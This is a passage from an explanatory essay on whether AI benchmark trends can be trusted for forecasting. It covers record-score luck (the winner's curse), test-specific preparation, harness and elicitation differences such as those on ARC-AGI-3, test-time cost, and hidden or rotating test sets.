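Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind the equal-practice experiment, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he explains why he thinks they worked anyway. For years, researchers competed on the same public test images in ImageNet, which is risky according to statistical theory. But models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other image collections. When researchers built a deliberately messy collection called ImageNot and trained the main models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

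Their accuracies did not carry over in this way. Hardt therefore regards rankings, not scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

The image models in these comparisons were all trained on the same data, whereas today's developers choose their own. Hardt accepts that a worse language model can now beat a better one if it has been prepared more for the test, and recommends giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. In his experiment with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner, this training changed the GSM8K rankings of 56 models by an average of 7.7 places, and moved one model by 21. Rankings of unequally prepared models are therefore much less reliable than those from the ImageNet years.

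Equal preparation isn't always possible, because it costs money, suitable practice data may not exist, and outsiders usually can't freely retrain the leading commercial models. Hardt also warns that rankings that combine many tasks are less stable, since adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

A forecaster couldn't predict a date from a ranking alone, even a perfect one, because the date also depends on how far apart the models are, and Hardt says that scores don't carry over from one test to another.

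### When targeting steepens a trend

If laboratories had always prepared for a benchmark to the same extent, the main effect would be to raise the scores without changing the slope of the trend. Growing preparation makes the slope steeper. Suppose the true horizon doubles every 6 months, and that over two years preparation goes from having no effect to doubling the measured horizon. The chart will show five doublings, four of them real, and the measured doubling time will be 4.8 months. If preparation then stays constant, the measured horizon will again grow at the true rate, but at twice the true value. A forecaster who extends the line from those two years assumes that the effect of preparation will keep growing.

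The slope can also change without any increase in total effort if laboratories shift their attention to the benchmarks that forecasters use. A new benchmark is most exposed to this, because the developers of the first models tested had never heard of it, but developers of later models may have prepared for it. The METR essayist suspects that the time-horizon chart has influenced large investment decisions, which would give laboratories a reason to care about it. Nobody has shown that any laboratory trained specifically for METR's tasks, but laboratories have clearly put more work into software agents, which would steepen the chart even if they ignored it. Much of that increase is real progress in programming, but it may not extend to fields that received less attention.

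The gain from practice on one type of task also seems to run out. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, the newer models improved little with extra practice, probably because they already had most of the benefit. The extra steepness in a benchmark's trend should therefore fade once laboratories have made most of the gain available from practice, but it can return each time forecasters adopt a new benchmark.

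## Does drawing the line through record scores bias it?

A trend line through the frontier scores can sit too high even if no answers leak and no laboratory prepares for the test, because every score contains some luck. A model that happens to suit the tasks on the test scores above its true ability, and a less lucky one scores below it. These errors average out to zero for a model chosen in advance, but for the model with the highest score they are positive on average, because good luck helps a model reach the top.

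The bias in record scores is an example of what economists call the winner's curse. When oil companies bid for drilling rights, the winner is often the company that most overestimated how much oil there was. A laboratory that publishes the best of many private variants exploits the same effect, but the effect also arises when every developer submits one model and reports the result honestly.

### The best of ten equal models

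An invented example shows how large the error can be. A benchmark has 500 tasks, and every model has a true ability of 80%, meaning that it would solve 80% of an endless supply of similar tasks. The standard error, which measures the typical luck in one score, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

If each model's luck is independent of the others', the expected record depends only on how many models take the test:

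| Models tested | Expected highest score | Excess over true ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 81.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 82.8% | 2.8 points |
| 30 | 83.7% | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 84.5% | 4.5 points |

Now suppose developers release ten of these models each year. The expected record is 82.8% after one year, 83.3% after two and 83.7% after three. The chart shows nearly a point of progress in two years, although no model is better than any other. The rise slows because it takes more and more attempts to beat a lucky score.

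The chance errors in real models' scores are correlated, which makes the effect smaller. Unusually easy tasks raise every model's score, and models built on similar data tend to solve the same tasks. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), and the best of ten scores is about 1.9 points too high instead of 2.8. At a correlation of 0.9, the excess is 0.9 points.

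### Estimating the excess on a real leaderboard

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the excess from a leaderboard's own data. They need a table with a row for each of the *N* tasks and a column for each model. Their method, called the m-out-of-N bootstrap, works as follows:

1. Draw *m* tasks at random, fewer than *N*, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each one. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, *m* is 268.
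2. Rank the models on this sample and find the winner.
3. Take the winner's score on the sample and subtract the same model's score on the full benchmark.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a smaller sample contains more luck than the full benchmark.

The researchers treat the full benchmark as the truth and a sample from it as the benchmark, to estimate how much winning on a sample exaggerates a score. They then subtract this estimate from the leader's score. Keeping whole rows when sampling preserves the correlation between models.

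The samples are smaller than the benchmark so that their noise swamps leads that came from luck. If two equally able models differ by a point through luck, full-size samples of 500 tasks will tend to reproduce that lead as though it were real. In a simulation with known true abilities, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Resampling all the tasks reduced the error to 0.46 points, and using smaller samples reduced it to 0.21.

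Among models of equal ability, the excess is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. Seven exceeded one point.

On SWE-bench Verified, the retired coding benchmark, two systems shared the lead at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is an average over the two tied places, and the estimate for first place alone is 1.12 points. If the leaderboard's 173 entries had been equally good and independent, the correction would have been nearly 5 points. It is much smaller because most entries were never close to the lead and all were tested on the same tasks.

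The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points, and none of those seven is good evidence on its own that the new leader was better than the old one. But luck explains less than half of the year's progress, because the old record contained luck too, and much of it cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. Since the median was 0.8 points, at least seven rises were that large, so the record gained at least 5.6 points in total. Even if the record had contained no luck at the start of the year, an excess of 0.9 points at the end would explain at most about a sixth of the gain.

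### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other, so that luck on the first half could not raise its score. After correction, the size of the winner's error fell from 2.38 points to 0.73 on average across the 14 benchmarks, and from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified. These errors are larger than those on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

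The method worked less well on small tests. For LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, it left 3.2 of the original 7.8 points of error. On Tau2 Airline, a set of 50 customer-service scenarios, it subtracted 1.6 points too many. It also overcorrects when the leader is far ahead, because luck contributes little to the score of a model that would win on almost any set of tasks. The method removes only the average error. In the simulation, the typical size of the error in the winner's score (the root mean square) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55.

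The method assumes a fixed set of models and tasks drawn independently from one population. SWE-bench doesn't fully meet this assumption, because tasks from the same software project may be easy or hard together. Allowing for this barely changed the estimate for SWE-bench Verified, from 1.12 points to 1.16. The mathematical proof also assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability, which the researchers call an idealization. The method uses each model's recorded results, so it doesn't account for chance variation between runs. It also can't detect leaks or selective reporting.

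Correcting a whole trend is harder because the set of models grows over time. A forecaster has to repeat the calculation at each record, using only the models that existed then.

### Records when models really are improving

In the example of equal models, all the apparent progress was luck. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, studied what happens when there is real progress as well. They had temperature records in a warming climate in mind, among other things, but the mathematics also fits benchmark scores. Each new value is the sum of random noise and a steady drift:

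X_n = Y_n + c × n

Here *Y* is the noise and *c* the real gain from one entry to the next. With no drift, the chance that the *n*th entry sets a record is 1/n, since each of the *n* entries is equally likely to be the highest. Records therefore become rare. With a steady upward drift, the chance usually settles at a fixed level instead. For one noise distribution, the Gumbel distribution, Franke and colleagues give the exact formula, with *c* measured in units of the noise scale:

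p_n = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

The paper is about how often records occur, but a forecaster needs to know how high they are. For Gumbel noise, the same calculation shows that the record's expected lead over the newest model's true ability is the noise scale multiplied by ln(1/p_n). The table applies this formula to noise with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as in the invented example.

| Real gain per model | Chance that the 30th model sets a record | Record's lead after 10 models | Record's lead after 30 models |
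|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3% | 3.2 points | 4.7 points |
| 0.1 points | 8% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |
| 0.5 points | 30% | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |
| 2 points | 76% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |

(The leads in the top row are larger than in the earlier example because Gumbel noise produces more unusually high scores than the normal distribution.)

When real gains are tiny compared with the noise, a line through record scores is much too steep. At 0.1 points per model, true ability rises by 2 points between the 10th and the 30th model, but the record rises by about 2.8. At 0.5 points per model, true ability rises by 10 points over the same span, and the record's lead over it grows by less than 0.1. The level is then slightly too high but the slope is nearly right, because new models soon beat old lucky scores.

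The table assumes that models arrive one at a time, each better than the last by the same amount. If the number of close competitors grows over the years, the record's lead grows too. In the first example, going from 10 equal competitors to 30 added 0.9 points to the lead.

### How few records there are

A forecaster who uses only records also throws away most of the data. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected record scores up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that tracked machine-learning results. They found 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks, or fewer than four per benchmark, and no benchmark had more than 13. By comparison, their 25 categories of speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, had 1,731 records. When a line is drawn through only four or five benchmark records,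 one lucky score near either end can tilt it noticeably.

These older data also help test whether luck alone could explain the records. If developers had kept drawing scores at a constant rate from a distribution that never improved, the time between records should have grown by a factor of about 2.7 with each new record. Erdil and Sevilla found that the gaps were roughly constant or grew slowly, which rules out this simplest version. Luck could still produce regular records if the number of attempts grew exponentially, but they doubt that explanation because one can fit almost any series of records by adjusting both the rate of attempts and the distribution.

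They also found that improvements usually shrink as a benchmark ages. In their fitted model, the tenth improvement is typically about a quarter the size of the first, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers). The luck in a score doesn't shrink at the same rate, so luck makes up a larger share of later records than of early ones.

### Other ways to draw the line

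A line through every model's score avoids the winner's curse because it doesn't select models whose high scores are partly luck. But it shows the progress of the average model, which depends on what developers release. If they release more small models, the average can stay flat while the best systems improve. Restricting the fit to each major developer's flagship models would help, provided the forecaster chooses them by a rule that ignores their scores.

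As a compromise between the average and the record, Zhang and colleagues, whose study also tested AIME 2025 for contamination, fitted a curve that about 98% of models should fall below, using some 7,000 evaluated models. They avoided the maximum because outlier scores were common in every family of models. Their method counts a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up to the 98% level.

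Luck still inflates a high quantile of the scores. In the example of equal models, the 98th percentile is 3.7 points above true ability, the same excess as for the best of 30 models. But this excess stays the same whether 100 or 10,000 models take the test, whereas the record keeps rising. A line fitted to the quantile is therefore too high, but it avoids the slope error that a growing number of models could cause.

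Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a curve fitted to one period's models still held for models from the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, more than the intended 2% of new models exceeded the curve. An excess made up of many models is better evidence of progress than a single record score.

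The 98% quantile curve relates scores to the computation used in initial training, so a forecaster would have to refit it against release dates. It also needs a lot of data, because with 20 frontier models the 98% quantile is practically the same as the record.

Correcting each record with the bootstrap works with fewer models and keeps the focus on the best one, but it needs every model's result on every task. Developers usually announce only the total score.

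Running the record-holder on new tasks of the same kind removes the bias, since luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over. Running it again on the old tasks would remove only the luck of the particular run. The new tasks must be as hard as the old ones, and the forecaster has to accept the new score even if it is lower, because choosing the higher of the two would bring the bias back.

Combining benchmarks addresses the shortage of record scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses many tests of varying difficulty to build a much longer series of ability scores than one test can supply. A wide mix of tasks should also reduce the effect of luck on any single test, though the highest combined score is still selected for being the highest.

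### Which trends it affects

Record-value bias matters most for small gains on small tests with many close competitors, such as the last few points on an ageing benchmark. Near the ceiling, it also depends on whether scores are measured in percentage points or log-odds. With 500 tasks, the standard error falls from 1.8 points at a score of 80% to 1.0 at 95%, but in log-odds it rises from 0.11 to 0.21. A forecaster who converts scores to log-odds to remove the ceiling therefore magnifies the effect of luck on the latest records.

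Drawing the line through record scores barely biases the trend on a benchmark where the frontier score rises by tens of points in a year or two. An excess of one to three points in the record scores is small by comparison, and part of it was already present at the start of the trend, so that part doesn't add to the measured rise.

The time horizon is fairly close to this case, despite its wide error bars. If three equally capable models each had a 95% interval of a factor of two in either direction, and their errors were independent, the longest of the three measured horizons would be about 35% too long on average, or 0.4 of a doubling. With intervals as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, it would be about 0.8 of a doubling too long. The wider intervals would then have added roughly 0.4 of a doubling to the record, which rose by about four doublings between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The real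 effect should be smaller, because the models share much of the error, including any mistakes in the human task times. The bias could therefore make a trend over one or two years slightly too steep, but it is much too small to explain the doublings since 2019.

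## Are scores from different years measured in the same way?

Scores from different years are often measured differently. To score a language model, an evaluator has to write the prompt, choose the tools and the scaffold, decide how many attempts count, and limit how long the model may reason and how much the run may cost. If these choices change over the years, the trend line mixes their effects with the models' progress.

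Some choices about how to run a benchmark affect scores much more than others. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss model averaged between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, depending on the prompt and sampling settings. With so few questions, that range is within the noise. The scaffold had a larger effect on SWE-bench Verified, where switching it changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic also ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of limits on computing resources, and it succeeded more often when the limits were looser.

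### One attempt or several

In single-attempt scoring, the model tries each task once. In best-of-*k* scoring, it tries *k* times and only the best attempt counts, so one success is enough. In majority voting, it also tries several times, but submits only its most common answer. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is

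1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | Best of three | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

(The last column assumes that all wrong answers are the same. Majority voting does better when they differ.)

If an evaluator gives an old model one attempt per task and a new model three, and counts any success, two equally good models can score 30% and 66%. The gap is usually smaller in practice because attempts at the same task aren't independent. For example, a model that always solves the same 30% of tasks still scores 30% with three attempts.

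Evaluators can't observe *p* directly. They run the model *n* times on a problem, count the *c* successes, and estimate the best-of-*k* score as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* are all failures. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* adds that a higher temperature, which makes answers more varied, can lower the single-attempt score while raising the best-of-100 score.

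Differences in settings once led to different GPQA Diamond scores for the same model. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to evaluation settings. When Epoch AI later checked top models, it found no significant difference between the developers' scores and its own. The problem now seems smaller for simple question-and-answer tests than for tests of agents.

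### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the scaffold can matter. It consists of small turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two top scores for the same model on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published them on the same day. They come from different scaffolds, which it calls harnesses:

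- The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes that it writes during the game.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and condenses a long history instead of cutting it off (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
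|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. High effort beat maximum effort on the adapter, but ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so chance could easily explain that result.

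ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison between companies. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score. Many news reports, including one by TNW, then compared that score with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got with the Standard harness.

That comparison makes the gain look far too large. OpenAI had already rerun GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, as it describes in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). From Sol to Astra, the gain is therefore 55 points on the Standard harness and about 62 points with OpenAI's preferred settings, but 92 points if one mixes the two. (The 62 is rough because it compares public games with private ones.)

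OpenAI's explanation of the low score is convincing. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained.

ARC Prize has good reason to restrict harnesses, though, because people can build a game's solution into them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wants to ban such harnesses but allow general settings that every customer can use. He accepts that different settings for different companies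 create "a potential parity issue", and wants evaluators to report the settings and the cost.

The adapter figure is better evidence of what Astra can do for a customer, but the Standard figure is better for a trend that includes earlier models, because most of them have no adapter score.

### How much better elicitation can add

Researchers were studying gains of this kind before agents became common. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training and expressed each one's benefit as a "compute-equivalent gain". A technique has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as multiplying its training computation by five would. Most had gains above 5, and some above 20.

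Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and made each answer about 10 times as expensive. On the programming test HumanEval, an agent scaffold called LATS had a gain of more than 10 at about 80 times the cost. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single one. But the gains are large enough to show that a model's score in 2021 could depend heavily on whether anyone had yet found a good way to prompt it.

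Newer data on scaffolds come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran 18 models on several benchmarks, usually with both a general scaffold and a specialised one. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that, in an extreme case, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, which they compare to two years of falling prices. The size of the benefit depends on how good the general scaffold was.

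The switch raised some models' scores and lowered others' on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. It also changed the ranking of models considerably on most benchmarks. A forecaster therefore can't correct old scores by adding the same number of points to each.

METR found much smaller effects on the time horizon when it reran two models in their developers' own coding products for *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). METR normally uses either ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result, or Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

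The commercial products may have had little advantage because their developers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR also gave the models large token budgets, which reduces the benefit of an efficient scaffold. When it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the horizon barely changed.

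METR's result suggests that scaffolds explain little of the recent rise in horizons. But it covers only two models, both fairly recent, so it can't show how much better the models of 2023 would do with today's scaffolds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also had too little data over time to estimate how scaffolds have improved.

### Old models and new models can both score too low

Suppose an evaluator measures a horizon of 30 minutes for an old model and 8 hours for one released two years later. That is four doublings, or one every 6 months. If the old model could have reached 1 hour with today's scaffold, only three doublings came from better models. The doubling time is then 8 months, and poor elicitation of the old model made the trend look too steep.

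If the evaluator instead tested the new model badly and it can really complete 16-hour tasks, there were five doublings, one every 4.8 months. Poor elicitation of new models therefore makes the measured trend too flat. If the evaluator understated the task length both models can manage by half, the errors cancel and the measured doubling time is right.

New models may score low partly because people want results soon after release, when the companies that host a model may still be fixing bugs. Epoch found cut-off answers, rejected requests and token limits lower than advertised, and hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Evaluators may also not yet support a model's new features, as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

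Spending caps can also lower new models' scores. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, although all 12 published Astra runs cost more. According to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, ARC Prize shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run and marks unfinished tasks as wrong. A cap that rarely affected older models could therefore lower the scores of newer, more expensive ones.

If evaluators always test models badly at launch and never rerun the tests, the error may affect only the level of the trend. A forecaster distorts the slope by combining carefully repeated scores for older models with hurried scores for the latest ones.

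Over many years, poor elicitation of old models is probably the larger problem, because useful techniques have accumulated. But rerunning the old models with these techniques might raise their scores less than expected, since Davidson and colleagues note that many techniques only work on sufficiently large models. Over the last few months of a trend, launch problems could easily matter more.

ARC-AGI-3's first results would have been very low even with better elicitation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI's settings had tripled that score, as they did for GPT-5.5's successor, the model would still have scored only 1.3%.

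### Cheaper answers and more expensive records

Newer models also use much more test-time compute. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time.

Among cost-efficient models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond and 12 on OTIS Mock AIME. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was also about 5, but the data were too sparse to be sure the price fell at all. The cost of running the best-scoring model, however, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can happen because each new record score takes far more computation than the last. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a higher score takes 100 times as many tokens, the total cost is 10 times higher.

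To see how much of the progress went with higher spending, the researchers fitted

log(s/(1−s)) = α + β × t + γ × log(price)

where *s* is the score, *t* the time in years and *price* the cost of running the benchmark. *β* is the yearly gain at a constant price. They also fitted the equation without the price term, which gives the ordinary trend.

| Benchmark | Yearly gain of the best-scoring models, any price | Yearly gain of cost-efficient models, constant price |
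|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The gains are in log-odds, the scale that stretches scores near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 90% is a gain of 2.2, which on GPQA Diamond takes 2.2 years on the ordinary trend and 3.2 years at a constant price. The difference is much smaller on the other two benchmarks, possibly because reinforcement learning improved models at mathematics and code without directly raising the cost of running them.

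Even the GPQA result depends on which models are compared. Controlling for price cut the yearly gain from 1.30 to 0.68 among 53 cost-efficient models, but made no difference among the seven record-setting models. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the paper's claim that about half of the measured progress is associated with higher prices doesn't clearly apply to the records that forecasters usually plot.

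### Is the extra computation real progress?

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord argues that part of the rise in time horizons came from increased spending, which can't keep growing at this rate. He used a METR chart of horizon against cost to work out what a model costs per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour, the same rate as a human engineer, on 2-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

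By these figures, one attempt by GPT-5 costs about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a 2-hour task, so the cost rises about 24-fold over the last 1.4 doublings of its time horizon. If the trend counted only affordable work, GPT-5 would be placed at 45 minutes. That is roughly six months behind its place on METR's chart, assuming a doubling time of 131 days.

Ord calls his evidence moderate. He had data on only a few models, read the values from a chart, and suspects that METR's cost estimates for OpenAI's models were several times too high. He also compared cost with horizon rather than release date, so he didn't measure how fast costs rise over time.

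The main reason to count the gains as real is that spending more on an older model doesn't reproduce them. Every AI curve on the chart flattens out, and when METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5, its result barely improved. Newer models reach longer horizons partly because they can use more computation, which is itself an ability. High costs also come down. If the price of GPT-5's 2-hour performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as prices did on GPQA Diamond and OTIS Mock AIME, it would drop from $240 to $10 in one and a half to two years. Astra's results also show that a better score can cost less.

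Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. METR's trend is suitable for predicting when an AI system will first be able to do a task at any price. That date matters most for dangerous abilities or a single valuable discovery. Someone who wants to know when companies will use AI for routine work has to add the time it takes for the cost to fall.

Even forecasters who want to know what is possible at any price can't assume that spending will always grow as it has. If the cost of a run rose tenfold each year, a run that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 million in three years. Once developers became unwilling to pay more, progress would slow towards the constant-price trend rather than stop. Evidence from the three benchmarks puts the slope of that trend about 10% to 30% lower.

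### Ways to make scores comparable

Using the same harness for every model removes one source of change, but a harness that suits one generation can handicap the next, as the Standard harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR partly avoids this problem by not using a single scaffold for every model. It used ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5, and preliminary measurements suggest that each was the better choice for that model.

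A fixed budget makes it harder to raise a score just by using more tokens, but the evaluator has to set it in either tokens or dollars. As tokens get cheaper, a fixed sum of money buys more of them every year. Ord notes that o1 does better than its successors o3 and GPT-5 when all three have few tokens, so OpenAI's models would appear to get worse under a small budget. The ECI has no fixed budget, since Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort.

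Plotting score against cost is better, because a forecaster can then draw a separate trend for each budget. ARC Prize's leaderboard does this by testing the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. METR gets a whole curve from one set of long runs. For each token count, it treats any attempt that hadn't finished by then as a failure. This probably understates what a model could do on a small budget, because METR tells the model how many tokens it has left, and a model with plenty left may use more than it needs. Some models submitted their answers only when their tokens had nearly run out, which produced sudden jumps at the end of the curves.

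Rerunning old models with current methods is the most direct check on the slope. Falling prices should make this cheaper, though hosts sometimes stop offering older models. The effect of a scaffold varies so much between models that an evaluator can't rerun one old model and apply the same correction to the others. It would be best to start with a handful of models from the early part of the trend, since errors in their scores affect the slope most and they had the least help from prompts and tools.

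## Do hidden, fresh and rotating tests remove the bias?

A developer can train on a test, or practise for it, only if it knows roughly what the test contains. Benchmark makers have tried to limit that knowledge by keeping questions secret, collecting new ones after the models' training data ends, and having people write new ones against the latest models. These remedies work best against memorised answers, but developers can still practise on similar tasks. Hiding questions also doesn't make them more typical of real work, remove the effect of luck on record scores, or determine which scaffold to use.

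### Keeping questions secret

A private holdout is a set of test questions that the maker keeps unpublished so that nobody can train a model on them. ARC Prize uses three levels of secrecy for its ARC-AGI tests. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, which requires sending the tasks to the developers' servers. It uses the private tasks to test competition entries, which run without an internet connection.

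A lower score on hidden tasks can reveal a leak, but only if the hidden and public tasks are equally hard. With ARC Prize's standard settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8% on hidden ones. OpenAI may have trained it on something like the public games, or those games may be easier.

People disagreed about whom the mathematics test FrontierMath was hidden from. Epoch AI built it with money from OpenAI, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know that. The funding became public in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model. Epoch then acknowledged that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch would check OpenAI's results on a holdout set the company hadn't seen.

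A laboratory that has the problems and promises not to train on them can still use them to compare versions of a model or see which areas of mathematics need more practice. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, but a forecaster should give more weight to scores on the holdout. To guard against accidental leaks, Epoch AI also shows models' full answers for only 10 public FrontierMath questions and makes readers pass a bot check before opening its logs.

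Keeping questions secret also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Humanity's Last Exam relied partly on the public to report wrong answers.

### METR's horizons without the public tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public: 1 of the 66 very short ones, 28 of the 157 in a set called HCAST, and all 5 in RE-Bench, a set of problems in AI research engineering. In March 2026 METR recalculated its time horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5% to 10%. But the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

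To find the cause, METR looked at the public tasks that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had not always solved.

| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: reinforcement learning for a chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: programming contests in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: fixing an embedding | 50% | 100% |
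| HCAST: symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: "which does worse" | 0% | 0% |

The RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. RE-Bench consists of optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does very well on others. METR therefore suspects the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

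This explanation is plausible, but METR's comparison can't show whether it is correct. All of RE-Bench is public, so removing the public tasks also removes a type of work at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. Removing them would lower the measured horizon whether the tasks had leaked or the model was really better at that work. METR could distinguish the two explanations by writing new private tasks in the style of RE-Bench and running both Claude models on them.

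Whatever the cause, the choice of tasks matters for a short trend. The fall in Opus 4.6's horizon is about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at METR's doubling time of 131 days. If o1's horizon is unchanged, using the private-only figure for Opus 4.6 raises the doubling time between the two models from 3.4 months to 4.1. Horizons at 80% success also changed more than those at 50%, and many recent models did somewhat worse on private tasks alone.

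### Private tests saturate too

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, asked whether hidden tests stay useful for longer. They studied 60 text benchmarks and measured how tightly the top five models cluster on each. With *s₁* for the best score, *s₅* for the fifth best and *n* for the number of questions, their saturation index is

S = exp(−(s₁ − s₅)² / SE²)

SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

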